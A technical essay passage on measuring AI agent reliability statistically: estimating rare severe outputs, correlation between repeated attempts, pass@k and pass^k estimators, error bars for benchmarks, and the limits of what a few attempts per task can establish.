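With enough access to a model, an evaluator can search for severe cases and still estimate how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe answers. It then creates variations of these prompts, accepts only those whose answers are at least as severe as the cutoff, and keeps the worst 10% of the new set, repeating this until enough answers reach the target level. The estimated frequency is the share of the final set that reaches the target, multiplied by 0.1 for each round of selection.

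For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,719, then to 8,118 and finally to the target of 20,000. A third of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. That many random prompts would have produced about one answer that long, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

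In four cases, Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five runs with a direct count from random prompts, and the average fell within the count's 95% interval each time. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. Unlike the straight-line forecast, their method lets researchers observe the severe answers and needs no assumption about the tail beyond them. It also requires them to provoke many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous when the failures are severe.

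Most of these results reflect only a tail over tasks. For the open-weight models, Eshra and colleagues fixed the answer to each prompt by always taking the most likely next token, so p is either 0 or 1. The two commercial models sampled their answers, so their figures mix variation between prompts with variation between attempts.

The estimates also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues build each prompt from tokens they select at random with the help of a second model, so the prompt may not make sense. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong answers 54.5% of the time with one source and 0.9% with another. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in deployment. An attacker who writes his own prompts isn't drawing from either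 source, so neither a sampled rate nor a straight-line forecast is an upper bound on what he can achieve.

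## Why failures repeat across attempts, and what that does to the independence assumption

The attacker in the previous section, with a 5% chance per attempt, reaches a 95% chance of success in sixty attempts only if the attempts are independent. In practice, an agent that has just failed a task usually has a below-average chance of succeeding on its next attempt. The task may be hard, so every attempt has a low chance of success, or something may link the attempts, such as a search tool that stays down all afternoon. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k still hold for hard tasks if the evaluator applies them to each task separately, but a link between attempts makes them wrong even for a single task.

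### Correlation that comes from the task

Draw a task at random and let the system attempt it twice. If the task has success probability p, both attempts fail with probability (1 − p)². Write m for the mean success rate (μ in the earlier formulas). Averaging over tasks gives:

P(both fail) = E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − m)² + Var(p)

The last step holds because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Two independent attempts would both fail with probability (1 − m)². Differences between tasks add Var(p) to this probability and so lower pass@2 by the same amount.

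The two outcomes therefore have a covariance of Var(p). Each has a variance of m(1 − m), so their correlation is:

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the outcome variance that lies between tasks. It is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. After one failure, the next attempt at the same task succeeds with probability m(1 − ρ), where m is the average success rate. In Rupawalla's banking tasks, ρ is about 0.42 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol. After a single failure, Claude's success rate falls from 44.0% to about 26%, and GPT's falls from 42.5% to about 11%.

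*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzes results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work with real software such as calendars, online shops and databases. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each, and 2,286 model-task pairs had complete results. The overall success rate was 23.6%. At that rate, three independent attempts would all fail 44.5% of the time and all succeed 1.3% of the time. In the data, all three attempts failed for 65.0% of pairs and all three succeeded for 12.5%. These counts imply a correlation between attempts (ρ) of about 0.58, but this partly reflects differences between the 22 models, so ρ for a typical single model is probably lower.

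### What the size of the correlation means

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 attempts at each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty. The last column below is calculated from their published correlations and between-task variances.

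| Level | Model | Success rate | ρ | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

GPT-4o almost always failed at Level 3, so its attempts were easy to predict, and its within-task variance (last column) was less than half of GPT-5's. Mustahsan and colleagues, who call a ρ below 0.5 poor reliability, nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent at that level. ρ is the fraction of the uncertainty about an attempt that disappears once the task is known, so it can be low when there was little uncertainty to begin with. This makes it a poor way to compare the consistency of systems with very different success rates. The within-task variance, which Mustahsan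 and colleagues also recommend reporting, is better for that.

Their estimates of ρ fall as the number of attempts grows. For GPT-5 at Level 3, ρ is 0.686 with two attempts per question, 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. They conclude that simpler tasks need 8 to 16 attempts for a stable estimate and complex ones at least 32. But most of the fall comes from their formula. A task's observed success rate over T attempts varies by chance even when p doesn't. This adds the within-task variance divided by T to the measured variance between tasks, and the formula doesn't subtract it. If the true ρ is 0.627, this error alone produces estimates of 0.686 with two attempts and 0.659 with four. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of the published two-attempt figure in five of the six series (GPT-4o at Level 3 is the exception). Subtracting the extra term avoids the bias with two or more attempts.

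The correlation also affects error bars. If an evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the average over n tasks with T attempts each has this variance:

m(1 − m)/(nT) × (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at the 53 Level 1 questions. If the attempts had been independent, the 95% margin of error would have been 1.4 percentage points. But the factor in the second bracket is about 36, so they carry only as much information as about 93 independent attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval from 14.0% to 31.4%, which is wide enough to reflect this.

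### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. The vote would make a few mediocre programs into one very reliable system if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that, unless every input is equally hard, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input, two programs both fail with probability (E[θ])² + Var(θ). This is the formula above with inputs in place of tasks and programs in place of attempts.

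Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defense problem, and each version ran on a million test inputs. On average, a version failed on only about 0.07% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict under independence. The experiment covered one program written by students, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere, but it was strong evidence against assuming independence by default.

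Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. For two AI systems with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same task and mean success rates m₁ and m₂, their result reads:

P(both fail) = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + Cov(p₁, p₂)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each of two systems always fails on its own fixed tenth of the tasks, and the two tenths don't overlap. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks, but they never fail on the same task. Diverse methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones.

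### When attempts at one task depend on each other

So far each task has had a fixed p and its attempts have been independent. Now take a single task with five possible approaches, only one of which works. An agent that picks an approach at random succeeds 20% of the time. Its chance of solving the task in five attempts depends on how it chooses after the first:

| Later choices | Correlation between attempts | At least one success in five |
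|---|---|---|
| Never repeats an approach | −0.25 | 100% |
| Chooses at random each time | 0 | 67% |
| Always repeats its first choice | 1 | 20% |

Each attempt, viewed alone, has a 20% chance of success in all three rows, so pass@1 is the same for all of them. Feedback or deliberate variety moves an agent toward the top row. A shared session can move it toward the bottom row, because an agent that can see its earlier reasoning may stick to it.

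The beta-binomial model covers the cases between the lower two rows. For each batch of attempts, it draws a success probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. Each attempt in the batch then succeeds independently with that probability. The mean success probability is a/(a + b) and the correlation between attempts is 1/(a + b + 1), so a mean of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 require a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

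After f failures in a row, the next attempt fails with probability (b + f)/(a + b + f), which here is (0.8 + f)/(1 + f). The chance of success halves from 20% to 10% after the first failure and falls to 4% by the fifth attempt. All five attempts fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.933 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 61%, so pass@5 is 39%. If attempts were independent, pass@5 would be 67%, a level that takes about 120 attempts to reach when failures are correlated in this way. The same correlation raises pass^5 from 0.03% to 5.9%.

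The attacker with a 5% chance per attempt would be even worse off. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, he would have only about a 21% chance of succeeding in sixty tries. But a developer can't count on this protection, because the attacker may be able to start a new session or change his method after each failure.

A cause of repeated failure makes attempts dependent when it is common to one batch but could be different in the next. A grader that breaks on Tuesday and works on Wednesday makes Tuesday's attempts dependent. A grader that always rejects the right answer lowers the success probability p, just as a hard problem does, and attempts can still be independent with that lower p. An ambiguous instruction may do either. If the agent chooses an interpretation afresh each time, the ambiguity is part of p, but if it keeps one for a whole session, the attempts in that session succeed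 or fail together.

### Links between attempts in practice

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents are inconsistent on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and 36% in all ten. In most experiments, the researchers ran each task three times, changed one condition, and ran it three more times.

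The researchers took the randomness out of three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and removing the numerical differences that come from how servers batch requests. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three shares were still below the models' average success rates of 26% to 29%, so some of the variation between runs must have come from outside the models.

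In another test, each of these models wrote one plan per task and followed it in all three runs, so a bad plan hurt every run. Qwen solved 21.9% of tasks in all three runs with a shared plan, almost the same as the 22.2% it solved at normal temperature without one. Because the runs shared a plan, repeated failures on a task could mean that the plan was bad or that the task was hard.

Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction to mention what the grading program checked. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 improved less. Some of these gains came from working around bad graders. One task asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but its faulty grader accepted only a document with exactly three unbroken strings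 of text. The agent failed all three runs, which would have looked like a lack of skill from the counts alone. When the rewritten instruction asked for three addresses with no other text, the agent succeeded in all three.

The study's retry experiment suggests a real link between attempts. Agents that failed received a message to try again, up to five times, and Claude completed 73.2% of tasks this way. In the original runs, which made three separate attempts at each task, Claude succeeded in 70.2% of attempts and solved 61.2% of tasks all three times. The remaining successes amounted to 27 per hundred tasks, with at most two on any one task, so Claude solved at least another 13.5% of tasks once or twice. Three separate attempts therefore solved at least 74.7% of tasks at least once, and retry sequences of up to six attempts did no better, probably because each retry inherited the earlier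 conversation and any changes the failed attempt had made to the desktop.

When the message also explained what was wrong, Claude's rate rose to 77.4%, and Kimi's rose to 72.7% from 62.3% with the bare message. The simulated user who wrote these explanations had information about how the task was graded, so a real user might be less helpful.

Learning from earlier attempts can also do harm. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents advice based on their own previous runs, each correctly labelled as a success or failure. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks in all three runs, up from 57.6% with clarified instructions alone. Claude's rate fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect Claude's rate dropped because it often worked through code, and the screenshots used to produce the advice didn't show the code's effects.

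Lee found that when an agent strays from the usual tools during a run, it becomes more likely to stray again. He counted a tool as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. In model–task pairs with both successful and failed runs, a call to an unusual tool raised the chance that the next call would also be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling a baseline of 18.1%. Restarting a run after the agent strays might therefore help.

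Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this. The calculation assumes that restarted runs would use the usual tools as much as successful runs do, and that straying causes failure. But an agent may also turn to unusual tools because the usual ones aren't working, and restarting the agent wouldn't fix a broken tool. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half of the task, which fits either explanation.

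### Why one batch cannot show the cause

Suppose an evaluator runs a batch of attempts at each task, with each batch in its own session. Attempts might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the other half. Alternatively, every task might have a 50% chance, with a coin toss at the start of each session deciding whether the whole batch succeeds. In both cases, about half the batches succeed entirely and the rest fail entirely, so the evaluator can't distinguish the cases by adding tasks or making the batches longer. Running a second session for each task would distinguish them, because every task would repeat its result in the first case, while about half would change in the second.

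Bruno de Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, makes the point general. It concerns exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. Any endless exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has exactly the same probabilities as the tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random beforehand. The results in one batch can reveal that bias, but they can't reveal whether it belongs to the task permanently or only to the session. (The theorem doesn't cover an agent that improves with practice, because order then matters, or one that never repeats an approach, because it eventually runs out of approaches.)

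*Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats p as the difficulty of a prompt for a given model. That is reasonable, but with one batch per prompt, the estimated difficulty also includes whatever else the attempts had in common. The source of the correlation matters when deciding whether to retry. In the beta-binomial example, if the correlation of 0.5 comes from the session, five attempts, each in its own session, have a 67% chance of at least one success. If it comes from differences between tasks, separate sessions don't help, and the average chance stays at 39%.

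In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more variation in repeated results than the Rasch model allows. That model gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Adding a beta-binomial term for extra variation greatly improved the fit on Toolathlon and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The extra variation could come from dependence between attempts, or from an agent being unusually good at some tasks for its overall ability, which a single ability score can't represent.

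### Crossing tasks, sessions and wordings

To separate these causes, an evaluator can run every task in every session with every wording of the prompt, and make at least two attempts at each combination. This is a crossed design. With 50 tasks, four sessions and three wordings, it takes 1,200 attempts. The sessions should differ in the things that might go wrong together, such as the day, the server and the tool accounts. The evaluator then compares pairs of attempts by what they have in common:

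| The two attempts share | Their correlation reflects |
|---|---|
| Task, wording and session | All the shared causes together |
| Task and wording | Lasting difficulty of the task in that wording |
| Task and session | Difficulty that survives rewording, plus session effects |
| Session only | Problems that affect every task in the session |

If the correlation is 0.6 for pairs that share all three and 0.4 for pairs from different sessions, then sharing a session accounts for the 0.2 difference. But estimating session effects requires many sessions. With only four, the evaluator has seen four draws of any problem that affects all tasks at once, no matter how many attempts each session contains.

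*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) crossed tasks with instructions, but not with sessions. It imitates quality-improvement projects in factories. An agent runs a series of statistical checks and should stop or change course when one fails. For example, it shouldn't calculate how well a process meets its specifications if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. An attempt counts as a success here only if every such decision is correct.

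Thirteen models attempted each of the 97 tasks three times, and many failures repeated. On the 18 tasks that call for a change of course, eight models each failed all 54 attempts. On the 31 tasks that call for stopping early, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on 10 tasks and failed all three on the other 21, so its observed ρ was 1. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 8 of these 31 tasks, and its ρ was about 0.5. Astra's results were also more all-or-nothing than Kimi-K3's on Thinkingbox, the customer-service benchmark.

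In a separate experiment, two models attempted 32 tasks three times under each of five instructions. With the standard instruction, Astra chose correctly in 21% of the decisions where it should have stopped or changed course. Its accuracy rose to 70% when the instruction added that a justified early stop counts as completing the task, and a paraphrase of the addition had the same effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 19% with the addition and reached 28% with the paraphrase. With the addition, Astra also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy on those decisions fell from 81% to 70%.

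Astra's failures under the standard instruction repeated so reliably that three attempts at a task gave little more information than one. A small change to the prompt eliminated many of these failures. An evaluator who used only the standard instruction would have learned how Astra responds to that instruction, but could easily have mistaken the result for a limit on its skill.

### Whether switching models restores independence

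An operator whose agent keeps failing can try a different model, and Littlewood and Miller's formula gives the conditions under which this helps. If two systems' success probabilities p₁ and p₂ have the same mean and variance across tasks, Cov(p₁, p₂) can't exceed that variance. Switching after a failure is therefore never worse on average than retrying the same system, provided the attempts are independent on any given task. The gain is larger when the two systems find different tasks hard.

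*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

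These figures are good evidence that models share misconceptions, or that they all tend to pick certain wrong answers. They don't measure the chance that a second model fails after the first has failed, because they cover only questions that both got wrong. A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to measuring this. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and random. However, some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, in which case the shared rejections were correct.

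Switching models can help a great deal on agent tasks. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 Thinkingbox tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved. If the 31 tasks Kimi-K3 never solved were unrelated to Astra's 147, about 9 would be expected to appear in both sets. The published totals are consistent with any overlap from 0 to 31, so they can't show whether the two models fail independently.

One DMAIC-Bench task is a counterexample. Inspectors' judgements had failed a consistency check, and failed again after the factory rewrote its criteria. On their first attempts, all 13 models calculated both results correctly but then analyzed the inspection data anyway, so choosing a different model would not have helped. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped when given explicit permission to do so.

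The scoring rule probably contributed to such agreement. Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report warns against relying on it. Experts reviewed 32 of these failures from the wider benchmark and found that in 17 reports the agent had acted on invalid evidence. In the other 15, it had withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A rule this strict applies to every model and every attempt, so it can produce failures that neither retrying nor switching models will avoid.

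Shared errors also make the checker that retries depend on less reliable. Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. The models that supplied the key overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. Similarly, if an operator has one model check another's attempts and both share a misconception about the task, the checker will accept the first wrong answer and the retries will stop.

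## What a few attempts per task can and cannot establish

Evaluators have to estimate a task's success probability p from a limited number of attempts, because attempts at long agent tasks take time and money. Even when the attempts are independent, evaluators can estimate an average well and still know almost nothing about either tail.

### More tasks or more attempts

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and makes n independent attempts at each. In terms of the between-task and within-task variance, the formula already given for the variance of the average success rate becomes:

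Var(average) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M

With a fixed budget of N = Mn attempts, the variance of the estimated average is Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/N. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the budget, while the first shrinks as the number of tasks M grows. The best way to estimate the average is therefore to make one attempt at each of N tasks.

This design is the worst for estimating the tails. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 attempts among tasks when the tasks' true success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the worst tenth of tasks has an average true success rate of 5%. The last column excludes the additional error from having few tasks.

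| Design | Standard error of the average | Largest k for a direct estimate of pass@k | Apparent success rate on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 attempt each | 1.6 points | 1 | 0% |
| 500 tasks, 2 attempts each | 1.8 points | 2 | 0% |
| 100 tasks, 10 attempts each | 3.2 points | 10 | 0.9% |
| 50 tasks, 20 attempts each | 4.3 points | 20 | 2.9% |

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the same score with a fifth of the runs. But an evaluator with only one run per task can't know whether the other four would agree. The paper's method uses part of the budget for repeated runs and counts how often two runs of a task disagree. An evaluator who doesn't need to cover every task can also skip a random subset and use the saved runs for repeats, with a wider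 interval to account for the skipped tasks.

### Keeping the task structure in the error bars

Error bars become misleading when an evaluator treats every attempt as a separate task, as GPT-4o's results on GAIA showed. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly from 0 to 1. The average success rate is 48.25%. Its standard error is 7.3 percentage points if the calculation groups attempts by task, but 2.5 points if it pools all 400 attempts. The pooled figure would be right for single attempts at 400 different tasks. With more attempts at the same 20 tasks, it keeps falling toward zero, while the true standard error in this setup can't fall below about 6.5 points.

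Resampling whole tasks is a simple way to avoid the mistake. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, ran 136 tasks four times under each condition. It computed its intervals from 5,000 random resamples of the tasks, keeping all the runs of each task drawn.

These error bars describe performance on a population of tasks. If the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, Var(p)/M drops out and only the randomness of the attempts remains. The SWE-bench study by Bjarnason and colleagues measured this randomness. One of the agents it tested was the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym framework. Over ten runs on the same 500 tasks, this agent's score averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

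That standard deviation implies a within-task variance of about 0.10 and a between-task variance of about 0.08. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of software issues, the average would therefore have a standard error of about 1.3 points as an estimate for all software issues, even with unlimited runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs each of two agents needs to detect a real difference between them on the benchmark. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the number is about 15.7 × (σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, their median, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36.

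A subset of a benchmark's tasks is sometimes enough to compare agents. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents on subsets of four benchmarks. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks reliably reproduced the full benchmark's decisions. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on the smaller SWE-bench Lite, more than a quarter of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks.

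On a fixed benchmark, the evaluator can also divide the attempts unevenly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a classical rule that gives each task attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of one attempt, where p is the task's success probability. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half always give the same result, the rule halves the variance of the average compared with an equal split. Since p is unknown beforehand, the evaluator first makes a few pilot attempts at every task and uses the results to allocate the rest. The estimate that combines the two stages is unbiased if the evaluator fixes their weights in advance.

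Saving attempts this way can make an estimate of the upper tail less accurate. A task with no success in the pilot looks predictable, so the rule assigns it few or no further attempts. But pass@k for large k depends mostly on whether p is zero or just small for such tasks.

### False tails

Having only a few attempts per task also makes tasks look more different than they are. Suppose every task has a success probability of p = 0.8 and the evaluator makes five attempts at each. By chance, 5.8% of the tasks will show two successes or fewer, and another 20.5% will show three. The tenth of tasks with the lowest scores includes all of the first group and some of the second, and its observed success rate is 47%. A reader of these results would think the system had a weak spot, even though it is equally reliable on every task. With twenty attempts per task, the observed success rate for the lowest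 tenth is still only 63%.

The upper tail has the same problem. If 100 tasks all have p = 0.1, a given task has a 0.86% chance of at least three successes in five attempts. The chance that at least one of the 100 tasks has three or more successes is 58%. An evaluator who reports the best task would then report a success rate of 60% or more for a task whose true rate is 10%.

The observed success rate for the worst tasks is too low on average. The apparent worst tenth is the group with the lowest observed rate among all groups of that size. The truly worst tenth is one of those groups, and its observed rate is correct on average. The apparent worst tenth's observed rate can be no higher than that. For the same reason, the apparent best tasks look too good on average.

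One remedy is to use half of the attempts to choose the worst tasks and the other half to score them. Bad luck that made a task look worse in the first half does not affect its score in the second. For a large number of tasks, the table compares this method with the ordinary one, which uses all ten attempts for both steps.

| Success rate on the worst tenth | Every task has p = 0.8 | A tenth of tasks have p = 0.2, the rest 0.8 |
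|---|---|---|
| True value | 80% | 20% |
| Chosen and scored on all ten attempts | 56% | 19.5% |
| Chosen on five attempts, scored on the other five | 80% | 32% |

Splitting the attempts removes the false tail in the first case but understates the real one in the second. Five attempts aren't enough to identify the hard tasks reliably, so about a fifth of the chosen tasks are easy. On average, the ordinary estimate is too low and the split estimate is too high, unless the selection is perfect or makes no difference. Reporting both gives the reader a rough range for the true value.

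Hierarchical shrinkage is another remedy. It pulls each task's observed rate toward the overall average m:

estimate of p = m + w × (observed rate − m)

w = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n)

The weight w is the share of the variance in the observed rates that reflects real differences between tasks. If the average is 60%, the intraclass correlation is 0.5, and each task gets five attempts, then w is 5/6, so the estimate for a task with no successes is 10% instead of 0%. If all tasks have the same p, w is close to zero and the false tail almost disappears.

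But the shrunken estimates have a variance of only w × Var(p), less than that of the true probabilities, so they make the worst tenth of tasks look too good. Shrinkage also pulls the estimate for a truly exceptional task toward those for ordinary ones. The evaluator can avoid the first problem by fitting a distribution to p and calculating the tail from it, but the result then depends on the distribution's assumed shape.

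### How finance divides the budget

Banks face the same problem when they estimate how much a portfolio could lose. As *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) explains, they simulate many outer scenarios for the markets, then run inner simulations within each to estimate the portfolio's profit or loss there. The outer scenarios correspond to tasks, the inner runs to attempts, and the CVaR over scenarios to task CVaR.

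In 2010 Gordy and Juneja analyzed how to divide a fixed budget between the two levels. According to *Sample Recycling Method* (2021), they minimized the mean squared error of several risk measures, including value-at-risk and expected shortfall. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) gives the best split of Γ total runs as Γ^(2/3) outer scenarios with Γ^(1/3) inner runs each, up to constant factors.

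These powers come from a trade-off between two errors. Noise in the inner estimates creates a false tail, which biases the result by an amount proportional to 1/n. Using only M scenarios adds variance proportional to 1/M. The mean squared error is therefore about A/n² + B/M for some constants A and B. With Mn fixed, this error is smallest when M grows as the square of n.

If 100 tasks with ten attempts each were the right split for 1,000 attempts, the right split for 8,000 would be 400 tasks with twenty each. Halving the error takes eight times as many attempts, compared with four times as many when estimating the average. The rule determines how the two numbers should grow together but not where to start, because A and B depend on the system and the tasks.

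It also assumes that the values are spread smoothly around the tail's cutoff, and on benchmarks they often aren't. When every task has p = 0.8, the bias falls only as 1/√n, from 33 points with five attempts to 24 with ten and 17 with twenty. When at least a tenth of the tasks have p = 0, the apparent worst tenth is exactly right with any number of attempts.

Two refinements from finance could help evaluators. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes a sequential scheme from 2011 that varies the number of inner runs per scenario when estimating the chance of a large loss. Evaluators would similarly make more attempts at tasks that might fall on either side of the cutoff. The 2023 paper on convergence rates also reports that roughly one inner run per scenario is enough if a scenario's value is a smooth enough function of its inputs,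 because neighbouring scenarios provide information about each other. To use this result, a benchmark would need a measured feature of its tasks that predicts p well, and few benchmarks have one.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

For a task with c successes in n attempts, the standard estimators are:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The first estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second is the share that contain only successes. Both are unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated evaluations, because every group of k attempts is a fair sample.

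If a model succeeds in three of five attempts, its pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 90% and its pass^2 is 3/10 = 30%. Putting the observed rate of 60% into the single-task formulas gives 84% and 36% instead. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut can draw the same run twice and count it as two independent attempts, so the published pass^20 figures on Thinkingbox tend to be too high. The same error makes pass@k too low.

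The unbiased estimators average over all groups of k attempts among the n available, so they work only for k ≤ n. They also become noisy as k approaches n. When k equals n, the pass@k estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. For a task with a 0.03 chance of success per attempt and twenty attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.04 for pass@1 but 0.50 for pass@20. Averaging over many tasks reduces both standard deviations.

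### What n attempts leave undetermined

Evaluators often want pass@k for a k far larger than n, and here more tasks don't help. Take two systems, C and D. On half of the tasks C succeeds with probability 0.2, and on the other half with probability 0.8. D always fails on 18% of the tasks, always succeeds on another 18%, and succeeds half of the time on the remaining 64%. Three attempts per task give these results:

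| Successes in three attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of C's tasks | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Share of D's tasks | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |

Three attempts per task cannot distinguish C from D, however many tasks are tested, even though C's pass@100 is almost exactly 100% and D's is 82%. A fourth attempt would show a difference, since C fails all four on 20.6% of tasks and D on 22.0%.

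Singh and Singh prove the general result. If tasks come at random from a population, the share with c successes in n attempts is C(n, c) × E[p^c (1 − p)^(n − c)]. This expands into a combination of E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[pⁿ], the first n moments of p. The complete set of counts determines these n moments and nothing else about how p is distributed. Because (1 − p)^k expands into powers of p up to the kth, pass@k is identified when k is at most n, meaning that an unlimited number of tasks would determine it exactly. For every larger k, some pairs of distributions give the same counts but a different pass@k, as C and D do for n = 3.

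The paper also gives two distributions of p that produce the same counts with 64 attempts per task. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so average failure follows a power law. In the other, p takes only a limited number of values, and average failure eventually falls exponentially. Counts from 64 attempts therefore can't establish that average failure will keep following a power law.

There are exceptions. If every task has the same p, then E[p²] equals the square of E[p], and two attempts per task are enough to show that p doesn't vary. The theorem also doesn't apply in the same way to a fixed list of tasks, where the distribution of each task's count determines that task's p. In practice, though, the evaluator sees only one count per task, which gives a rough estimate of p.

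To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' public data, which has 10,000 attempts at each problem. They asked what an evaluator who made only 16 or 64 attempts per problem would know about the average chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row, even with an unlimited supply of problems of the same kinds. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems.

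| Problems and model | Failure after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Highest ÷ lowest | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

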